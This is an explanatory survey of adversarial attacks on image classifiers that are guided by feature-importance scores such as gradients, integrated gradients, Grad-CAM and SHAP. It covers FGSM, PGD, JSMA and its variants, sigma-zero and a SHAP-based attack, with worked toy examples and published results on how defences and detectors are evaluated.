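# Adversarial attacks on images guided by feature importance, and how well defences withstand them

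## How a small change misleads a classifier, and what an importance score measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the machine-learning model mislabel it. Some attackers use feature importance to choose where to make the change. They score each pixel, or each feature inside the model, by how much it affects the model's output, and then alter the places with high scores. Defenders work on two tasks: detecting manipulated images and labelling them correctly. A system can detect a manipulated image and still mislabel it, because signs of tampering may not reveal what the original image showed.

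In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with such a change. They could make one from every image they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. Random changes did much less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, but it fell to zero with adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation and on which the network gives the wrong output.

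### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes in an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability.

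Take an image of three pixels, x = (1, 0.5, 0): one white, one mid-grey, one black. A toy classifier sorts such images into class A and class B. Class B always has a logit of 2.6. The logit of class A is

S(x) = h · (2 + 2x₂) − 3x₃, where h = min(1, 2x₁)

The factor h increases with the brightness of pixel 1 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. For this image, h = 1 and S = 3, so A has the highest probability, 60%.

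The derivative of S with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel brightens. For this image the derivatives are 0, 2 and −3. A slight change to pixel 1 doesn't change the score for A, because h has levelled off, while brightening pixel 3 lowers the score quickly. The model's Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for every class and pixel.

### How large a change counts as small

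Without a limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture, so experimenters set a perturbation budget, which caps the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used measures of that size. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L2 is the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

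Suppose the attacker darkens pixel 2 by 0.1 and brightens pixel 3 by 0.1. The image becomes (1, 0.4, 0.1), S falls to 2.5, and the label flips to B. This perturbation has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.14 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. Brightening pixel 3 alone by 0.14 also flips the label, with an L0 size of 1 and an L2 and L-infinity size of 0.14. The two perturbations are equally large by L2, but a one-pixel limit allows only the second, and a limit of 0.1 per pixel allows only the first.

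The gap between the measures is much wider on real images. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This can alter every pixel, but no value changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. They caution that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

Published perturbation sizes are also not always directly comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their average distortion of 0.058 on a 784-pixel digit is an L2 size of about 1.6. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels changes. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) call each channel value a pixel.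 Their attack uses one of the importance scores described below.

### The two baseline attacks: FGSM and PGD

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them still and raise the loss by adjusting the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from a straight-line approximation of that loss. Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i, and ηᵢ for the change to that pixel. For small changes,

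L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

If no pixel may move by more than ε, each term is largest when its pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the derivative's sign. The attack is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of all the gᵢ. For the three-pixel image the loss derivatives are 0, −0.80 and 1.20. With ε = 0.1 the formula leaves pixel 1 alone, darkens pixel 2 and brightens pixel 3, which is the two-pixel change above. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.20; it actually rises by 0.23.

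The sum also explains why tiny changes are enough on real images. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at ε. Random noise has no such effect because its positive and negative effects on the output cancel on average. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after an imperceptible FGSM change, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

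FGSM keeps only the signs of the derivatives, so it moves a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as one with a huge derivative. This does not weaken the attack under an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker has no reason to rank pixels. Ranking helps when the budget limits the number of altered pixels or the total size of the change. For example, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works under an L0 budget and uses derivatives to choose which pixels to alter.

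Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM in many small steps. It begins at a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) )

Here Π stands for the move back inside. Recomputing the gradient matters because a deep network's loss curves, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a little further on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from two small image collections and does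 not prove the conjecture, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### Four importance scores

The raw gradient is the oldest of the four importance scores in common use. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the absolute value of the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel and display the results as a saliency map. For a colour image, they keep the largest value among a pixel's three channels. They use the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. They interpret a high value as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. The raw gradient therefore measures local sensitivity, which is 0, 2 and 3 for the pixels in the three-pixel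 image.

The output's sensitivity to an input differs from that input's contribution to the present output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show the difference in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire rise. The same applies to pixel 1 of the toy image.

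Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, often an all-black picture. It adds up the derivatives along the straight line from baseline to image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all pixels then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The picture a fraction α of the way from black to the toy image is (α, α/2, 0). The derivative for pixel 1 is 4 + 2α up to the halfway point and zero afterwards, which integrates to a score of 2.25. Pixel 2 gets 0.75, and pixel 3, which is black in both pictures, gets 0. The total is 3, which equals the rise in S. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network per image.

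Grad-CAM works on features inside the network and produces a much coarser map. A convolutional network slides many small filters over the image, and each filter yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where in the picture its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last layer of such maps, where the features are most specific to a class but still have a location. For each feature map Aₖ they average the derivatives of the class logit over all grid positions, which gives a weight αₖ. The importance map is

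max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

For the VGG and AlexNet networks the grid is 14 × 14. Each cell covers a block of 256 pixels in VGG's usual 224 × 224 input, so an attacker can use Grad-CAM to find the dog's head but not to pick out single pixels. The cut at zero also removes regions that count against the class, and strengthening those regions is one way to attack.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Start with every pixel absent, add the pixels one at a time, and record how much the output changes when pixel i arrives. The SHAP value of pixel i is the average of that change over all possible orders of arrival. Grouped by the set S of pixels already present,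 among n pixels in all, the average becomes

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v is the model's output when only the pixels in the set are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing the output that meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output (counting a constant for the output with everything absent), an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

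### Exact Shapley values for three pixels

The image has three pixels, and an absent pixel is treated as black. Pixel 1 alone gives S = 2, and pixels 1 and 2 together give S = 3. Any set without pixel 1 gives S = 0, because h is then zero and pixel 3 is black whether it is present or absent.

| Order of arrival | Pixel 1 adds | Pixel 2 adds | Pixel 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
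| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pixel 2 adds something only if pixel 1 is already there, so the two share the credit for their joint effect. Integrated gradients splits the same total slightly differently, 2.25 to 0.75. Neither split is an error. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ more, the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁, while the Shapley method gives each variable half. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

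The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. If "absent" means white instead of black, pixel 1 already has its baseline value and scores 0, pixel 2 scores −1, and pixel 3 scores 3. Here the scores are set beside the smallest change to each pixel, on its own, that takes S down to the 2.6 of class B:

| | Pixel 1 (white) | Pixel 2 (grey) | Pixel 3 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, without sign | 0 | 2 | 3 |
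| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Shapley value, black baseline | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, white baseline | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Change needed to reach the boundary | 0.57 darker | 0.20 darker | 0.13 brighter |

The gradient ranks the pixels correctly for an attacker who wants the smallest change, while the black-baseline scores rank them backwards. But the black-baseline Shapley values give the right order for an attacker who blacks out whole pixels, because blacking out pixel 1 lowers S by 3, blacking out pixel 2 lowers it by 1, and pixel 3 is already black. How well an importance score guides an attack therefore depends on whether the change it measures resembles the change the attacker makes.

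A linear model shows how a gradient differs from a SHAP value. The gradient for input i is its weight wᵢ for every image. Under Lundberg and Lee's formula for independent inputs, the SHAP value is wᵢ times the difference between the input's value and its average, so an input at its average value scores zero even if its weight is large.

In real images, the number of sets doubles with each pixel. A 784-pixel digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, so experimenters use estimates of SHAP values. It is also harder than in the toy example to define what it means for a pixel to be absent. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values the missing inputs could take, given those that are present, and usually simplify by treating the inputs as independent. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a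 survey of these methods, that the Shapley values then differ according to whether the averaging accounts for that dependence. They also cite a comparison of six importance methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Attackers, defences and the numbers that describe them

As defined here, all four scores except SHAP need the model's derivatives, and so does FGSM. That makes them tools for white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that the attacker builds on a substitute model and then tries on the target. It works because models tend to make the same mistakes, though the overlap varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits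 made for one network on other networks, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

A defence's accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to test it. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples that they made by applying PGD to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 46% of images correctly against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks.

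That network is a classifying defence, which tries to give the manipulated image its correct label. A detector only decides whether somebody has manipulated the input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) treats detection as a separate family of defences, applied before the image reaches the classifier. If the detector flags the image, the system can decline to output a label, which is called rejection. To output the right label, the system needs more information, because with ten classes, a correct flag on a mislabelled image still leaves nine possible labels.

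The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as access to the model. A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed to get around it, and the results can differ greatly. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% in its first tests. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why those attacks failed on distilled networks, built new ones, and found adversarial examples for 100% of images.

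These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attacked images that the classifier gives a wrong label, or one particular wrong label if the attack is targeted. The rate depends on which images are counted. If a classifier already mislabels 20% of clean images, those errors count as successes for an untargeted attack unless the experimenter excludes them.

A detector is evaluated by its true-positive rate, the share of manipulated images that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both are needed, since a detector that flags every image has a true-positive rate of 100%. Even when both rates are good, most flagged images can be clean if manipulated images are rare. Suppose the rates are 95% and 5%, and one image in a thousand is manipulated. Among 100,000 images, the detector flags 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and 4,995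 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images are manipulated. For a system that both flags and labels images, robust accuracy with detection counts an attacked image as a success if the system either rejects it or labels it correctly.

Carlini and Wagner explain that attack experiments give an upper bound on robustness, while proofs give a lower bound. In the toy model, FGSM with ε = 0.1 flips the label, so the smallest successful L-infinity change is at most 0.1. Showing that no change below 0.08 works requires analysing the formula. Such proofs are much harder for real networks, and most of the evidence comes from attacks. A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, and a successful black-box attack also shows that an outsider can find it. If a detector or a classifying defence withstands fixed attacks, the result applies only to those attacks and perhaps similar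 ones. Withstanding a competent adaptive attack is stronger evidence, but a better attack might still succeed. A theorem covers every attack within its budget, provided that the real model and data meet its assumptions.

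## White-box experiments that choose pixels by the model's derivatives

The best-known attack that ranks pixels before changing them is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it for a white-box attacker who wants the model to assign a particular wrong label, the target class, while changing as few pixels as possible. Later experiments confirm that derivatives are a good guide to which pixels to change, but give much less support to JSMA's way of combining them.

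### How JSMA scores pixels

JSMA starts from the Jacobian. For each pixel i, the attacker takes two numbers from it: aᵢ, the derivative of the target class's output, and bᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. If the attacker plans to brighten pixels, the score is

S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and S(i) = 0 otherwise

The first condition means brightening the pixel raises the target's output, and the second means it lowers the sum of the other outputs. An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses both signs.

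Papernot and colleagues explain why derivatives matter using a two-input network trained to compute logical AND. Its output should be close to 1 only if both inputs round to 1. At (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, which is right. At (1, 0.43) it is 0.95, which is wrong because 0.43 still rounds to 0. A step of 0.06 in one input moves the output by 0.84. Near (1, 0) the derivative is small and a step of the same size has little effect, so an attacker who knows the derivatives can avoid wasting changes there.

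In a classifier with many classes, few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. Take a pixel p with a = 5 and b = 0.1, and a pixel q with a = −0.5 and b = −6. Brightening p raises the target's output strongly but also raises the other outputs slightly, so p scores zero. Brightening q lowers the other outputs strongly but also lowers the target's a little, so q scores zero too. For the pair, the attacker adds the derivatives first:

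S(p, q) = (a_p + a_q) · |b_p + b_q| = 4.5 · 5.9 = 26.55

Each pixel makes up for the other's small flaw. The attack is then a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that is still available.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full white and take them off the list.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target label or no budget remains. Otherwise return to step 1.

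The attacker never undoes a change. If an early choice turns out badly, the only remedy is to alter more pixels.

### The choice between logits and probabilities

"Output" in these formulas could mean the logits or the softmax probabilities, and the choice changes what the score measures. Papernot and colleagues use the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the scores less accurate.

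Probabilities always sum to 1. If brightening pixel i raises the target's probability at a certain rate, the other probabilities together must fall at exactly that rate, so bᵢ = −aᵢ. The two conditions become one condition, aᵢ > 0, and the score becomes

S(i) = aᵢ · |−aᵢ| = aᵢ²

When computed on probabilities, JSMA's score is the square of the derivative of the target's probability. Squaring does not change the order of positive numbers, so JSMA ranks pixels by the derivative itself, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives. The score can give a different ranking only when it is computed on logits.

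JSMA scores computed from logits are partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every image but have different JSMA scores.

In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) ran both versions on networks without a working defence. For each image they counted only the target class that took the fewest steps to reach. Both versions succeeded on every image, but the logit version needed nearly three times as many changes:

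| Average number of values changed | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 17.5 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

This contradicts the original advice to use logits, at least for ordinary networks. The advice holds for networks with defensive distillation, which makes the derivatives of the probabilities close to zero. On those networks, the versions that use probabilities succeeded on at most 5% of images, while those that use logits succeeded on more than 95%.

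### The original result on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of three parts of MNIST and tried to make LeNet misread every image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could alter at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 of 784. It reached the target label in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful attempts altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of attempts.

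The changes are visible as white specks on a black background, but people can usually still read the digit. In an online test, participants correctly named 95.3% of the original digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels altered, and 71% of those with more altered. Papernot and colleagues also noticed that the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered digits than in the originals, though they did not expect this to work as a detector everywhere.

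Two other results suggest that the scores pick up something about the classes. When the researchers ran the attack on an all-black image, the pixels it turned white formed recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. The share of pixels with a score above zero in the unaltered image also roughly predicted how hard it would be to turn one digit into another. Images of any digit were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7, and easy to turn into a 0, an 8 or a 9.

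The 97% figure was measured on one small network from 2015. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) tested JSMA with the same cap on a LeNet that classified 99.49% of clean test digits correctly, and the attack succeeded in 87.34% of attempts. On a LeNet with 98.94% clean accuracy, it succeeded in 96.7%. The two networks differed by about half a percentage point in clean accuracy but by about nine points in the attack's success rate, so JSMA results from different papers are hard to compare unless the networks are the same.

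### Why the pair search does not scale

A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 channel values, which form about 11.3 billion pairs, or about 37,000 times as many. The attacker must score every pair again at each step, and storing one four-byte score per pair would take 45 gigabytes. If a photograph also needed changes to 4% of its values, the attack would take about 3,000 steps.

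The Jacobian also grows, because it has one row for each class. It contains 7,840 derivatives per image for a digit classifier with ten classes, and about 150 million for a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes. An attack such as PGD needs only the gradient of a single loss, which has one entry per input value.

The pair search is unnecessary when pixels are scored using probabilities, because the attacker can sort the pixels once and take the top two. The logit score does require the search, and the extra computation is worthwhile only if that score finds better pixels.

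### Repairing the score

Combey and colleagues identify a flaw in the logit score, which is that JSMA adds up the derivatives of all non-target classes equally. Suppose the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, the target class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01 and every other class zero. The attacker only has to get class 2 above class 1. Class 3 hardly matters, and the classes at zero can't fall any further, yet their derivatives count as much as class 1's.

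Some invented derivatives show how much damage this can do. Let there be ten classes, and let brightening a pixel change the target's logit at a rate of 1, class 1's at −0.5, class 3's at 0 and each of the seven remaining logits at 0.2. The non-target derivatives sum to −0.5 + 7 · 0.2 = 0.9. That is positive, so the pixel scores zero. Yet brightening it is an excellent move, as the exact derivative of the target's log-probability shows. Writing Z for logits and F for probabilities, that derivative is

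∂ log F_t / ∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over the non-target classes k. For this pixel it equals 0.51 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.76, a rapid rise.

Weighted JSMA corrects the flaw by multiplying each non-target derivative by that class's probability before summing. The pixel above then scores 1 · 0.25 instead of zero. Taylor JSMA also multiplies the derivatives by the distance between the pixel's current value and full white. A pixel at 0.9 with a derivative of 3 can raise the output by only about 0.3 before it reaches white, while a pixel at 0.2 with a derivative of 1 can raise it by about 0.8. The original score ranks the first pixel higher, but the Taylor score ranks the second higher because it accounts for how far the attacker will actually change each pixel.

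Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks with the same maximum number of steps, on test images that the networks labelled correctly when clean:

| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, average values changed | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, average values changed | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

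The averages cover successful attempts only. The improved attacks also succeed on stubborn images where JSMA fails, so these averages probably understate their advantage.

The weighting brings the score closer to the plain derivative of the target's log-probability, which suggests that an attacker could get much the same benefit by using that derivative instead of the logit score. Combey and colleagues' attack on a network that reads traffic signs supports this. They accepted any wrong label and altered exactly 1% of the values. On logits, the original score succeeded on 65.9% of images and the weighted score on 75.4%. The original score on probabilities, which amounts to the plain derivative, succeeded on 75.3%. With 2% of the values altered, the three rates were 81.2%, 89.4% and 88.6%. The Taylor score on logits did better than all three, at 78.6% and 93.1%, so taking account of how far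 each value can still move does help.

Maximal JSMA, the main proposal of Wiyatno and Xu, keeps JSMA's score but considers more options. At every step, the attacker considers all classes as possible targets, and both brightening and darkening, then makes the highest-scoring change. With probabilities as the outputs, this took fewer changes than ordinary JSMA on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on Fashion-MNIST (18.8 against 17.5) and CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The comparison favours ordinary JSMA, because its figures assume that the attacker has tried every target class and kept the best result, whereas Maximal JSMA needs only one run and doesn't require the attacker to choose a target.

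### Removing unimportant changes instead

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with an image that the network already mislabels and uses importance to decide which changes to drop. As Combey and colleagues describe it, the attacker first runs an L2 attack, which may alter every pixel, then finds the changes that have little effect on the output and eliminates them. Repeating this leaves a small set of changes needed for the attack to succeed.

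On 100 CIFAR-10 images, this attack reached the target label in 99.89% of attempts and altered 25 values on average, about a third fewer than Taylor JSMA. But it took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one image, compared with 100 seconds for the improved versions of JSMA.

The gap is narrower when any wrong label will do. Combey and colleagues timed several attacks on the first 1,000 test images of the traffic signs:

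| Attack | Success rate | Average values changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA without a target | 91.35% | 20.66 | 1 hour |
| Taylor JSMA without a target | 96.87% | 15.86 | 11 minutes |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 2.1 hours |
| Maximal JSMA with weighting | 99.37% | 15.52 | 1.8 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 3 days |

The attack that takes three days changes two fewer values per image than the weighted version of Maximal JSMA. It therefore gives a defender who wants to know how robust a network is a tighter bound on how few changes are enough for an attack to succeed, but the faster attack may be the only practical choice for somebody who has to test many networks.

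### Swapping the saliency rule in and out

All these comparisons are between complete attacks, which differ in several ways at once. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) isolated the saliency rule by splitting well-known attacks into components and recombining them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The components include four loss functions, four optimisers (methods for taking steps along the gradient) and three options for the saliency rule: JSMA's, one from an attack called DeepFool, and none. DeepFool's rule compares the true class only with its nearest competitor, whereas JSMA's adds all the other classes together.

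Their main measure on MNIST was the smallest budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, that brought the network's accuracy below 1%. These are the results for L0 attacks that take plain gradient steps from the original image:

| What the attacker pushes on | No saliency rule | JSMA rule | DeepFool rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
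| Carlini-Wagner loss | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Ratio of logit differences | 0.10 | never below 1% | 0.16 |

The first row under "JSMA rule" is JSMA itself. Without its saliency rule, the same attack needs a budget of 0.12 instead of 0.17. Results with two other optimisers are similar, and with the fourth, no L0 attack got accuracy below 1%. In the twelve remaining matched comparisons, JSMA's rule was never better than no rule. It tied twice, did worse seven times and failed three times. The DeepFool rule did better than no rule in six of the twelve. This fits Combey and colleagues' diagnosis, since the DeepFool rule also ignores classes that are not close competitors.

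This experiment uses a modified version of JSMA that has no target class and picks single pixels instead of pairs. Sheatsley and colleagues found single pixels at least as effective in their implementation. The budgets are much larger than the 4% in the 2015 paper, mainly because the 4% is an average over successful attacks, while getting accuracy below 1% requires defeating the most resistant images.

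A second analysis used all seven datasets, only three of which contain images. It compared attacks by how closely each one followed, over the whole range of budgets, the best result that any of the 576 achieved. Attacks without a saliency rule did better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons. On this measure, JSMA's rule is likely to beat DeepFool's for L0 attacks on MNIST, the reverse of the order in the table. Both results can be true because an attack may lower accuracy quickly at small budgets and still leave a few images that need a large one.

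How well JSMA's rule for choosing pixels works also depends on how the defender trained the network. On CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples, attacks without a pixel-choosing rule beat attacks using JSMA's rule in 79% of paired comparisons. On normally trained networks, the two were about even.

### Sparse attacks by optimisation

Newer attacks on an L0 budget mostly do without a separate ranking step. The obstacle is that the number of altered pixels is a count. It jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and then stays put, so it has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth formula. A change of size δ to one value contributes

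δ² / (δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996 of an altered value, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attacker uses gradient steps to minimise the average of these counts over all input values, plus a loss that falls to zero once the network mislabels the image.

Each step changes all the values at once, and then the attacker deletes every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises when the network mislabels the current image, so more changes are deleted, and falls when the network labels it correctly. After 1,000 steps, the attacker keeps the successful image with the fewest changes. The deletions are essential, because the attack altered every value slightly when the researchers left them out.

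The main difference from JSMA is that σ-zero can drop any pixel it chose earlier. How much a pixel matters depends on which others have changed, as with pixels 1 and 2 of the toy image, so a pixel that looked important at the start can become redundant. JSMA recomputes its scores after each pair but keeps all its earlier choices.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks, including a standard ResNet-18 that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. For half of the test photographs, σ-zero fooled this network by changing no more than five of roughly 150,000 channel values. The closest competitor needed up to seven changes to do the same and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. VFGA, an attack that adds noise to selected values and searches for a set that works, needed up to 14 changes and used more than 40 gigabytes of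 graphics memory.

The σ-zero experiments did not include JSMA, so the evidence that σ-zero finds smaller changes than JSMA is indirect. Comparing their published numbers would also favour σ-zero, for two reasons. Any wrong label counts as a success for σ-zero, while the original JSMA aims for a particular one. The σ-zero results also count images that the network already mislabels as needing no changes, which lowers the median for inaccurate networks.

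Cinà and colleagues also ran attacks that work within a fixed number of changes. One of them, Sparse-RS, searches at random and uses no derivatives at all, which gives a measure of what derivatives are worth. Here are the success rates on three of the networks, the first and third of which had training against adversarial examples:

| Network and number of values the attacker may change | Sparse-RS (no derivatives) | Sparse-PGD (derivatives) | σ-zero (derivatives) |
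|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 24 values | 98.9% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, 100 values | 89.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, a robust network, 100 values | 45.9% | 66.3% | 78.8% |

The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two variants. Random search matched the best derivative-based attack on small images of digits, although it was given twice as many steps. It fell well behind on photographs, which have far more pixels to search. Derivatives are therefore most useful on large images, where JSMA's search over pairs of pixels also becomes impractical.

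σ-zero does not win everywhere. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against another kind of sparse attack, Sparse-PGD succeeded on 84.6% of images with 50 changes and σ-zero on 82.7%. In AttackBench, a comparison of more than 100 gradient-based attacks, σ-zero came close to the result of running every attack and keeping the best for each image, though some of the same researchers built both the attack and the benchmark.

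How strong a defence appears can depend considerably on the attack used to test it. On another CIFAR-10 network, trained against sparse attacks, FMN, a fast older method, needed a median of 52 changes to fool it, while σ-zero needed 32. Testing only with FMN would have overestimated the number of changes the network can withstand by more than 60%.

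## White-box experiments that use SHAP values and other importance maps

JSMA and its successors rank pixels by derivatives, but SHAP values can rank the same pixels in the opposite order. In January 2026, Mollard and colleagues published an attack guided by SHAP values that beat FGSM on three of four image collections, but they did not give the two attacks the same budget. In a later experiment with matched budgets, a gradient-based importance map improved ordinary attacks, but a specialised attack did better without any map.

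### How the SHAP attack works

Mollard and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of all the pixels in 500 images against the pixels' brightness. The points for a single pixel position across the images often lie near a rising or falling line, and sometimes near a curve. All these lines reach a SHAP value of zero at about the same brightness, so together they look like a butterfly, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. The narrow part lies at a brightness of about 0.4 for photographs of animals and at 0.3 or below for handwritten digits and human faces.

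The attacker moves pixels that support the current class towards the neutral brightness, where they contribute nothing, and moves pixels that count against the class towards 0 or 1, where they count against it most. Mollard and colleagues think both changes are necessary because pixels are correlated. If the attacker only neutralised the supporting pixels, the network could still recognise the shape from the gap they leave.

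The update rule has three settings: a strength ε, a threshold v for the SHAP value and an edge parameter h for the brightness. For a pixel with brightness x and SHAP value φ, the published formula is

x′ = x − ε · |φ| if x ≥ 1 − h and |φ| ≥ v

x′ = x + ε · |φ| if x ≤ h and |φ| ≥ v

and all other pixels stay as they are. As a starting point, Mollard and colleagues recommend ε = 1/(20σ) and v = 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the SHAP values, and h between 0.2 and 0.3.

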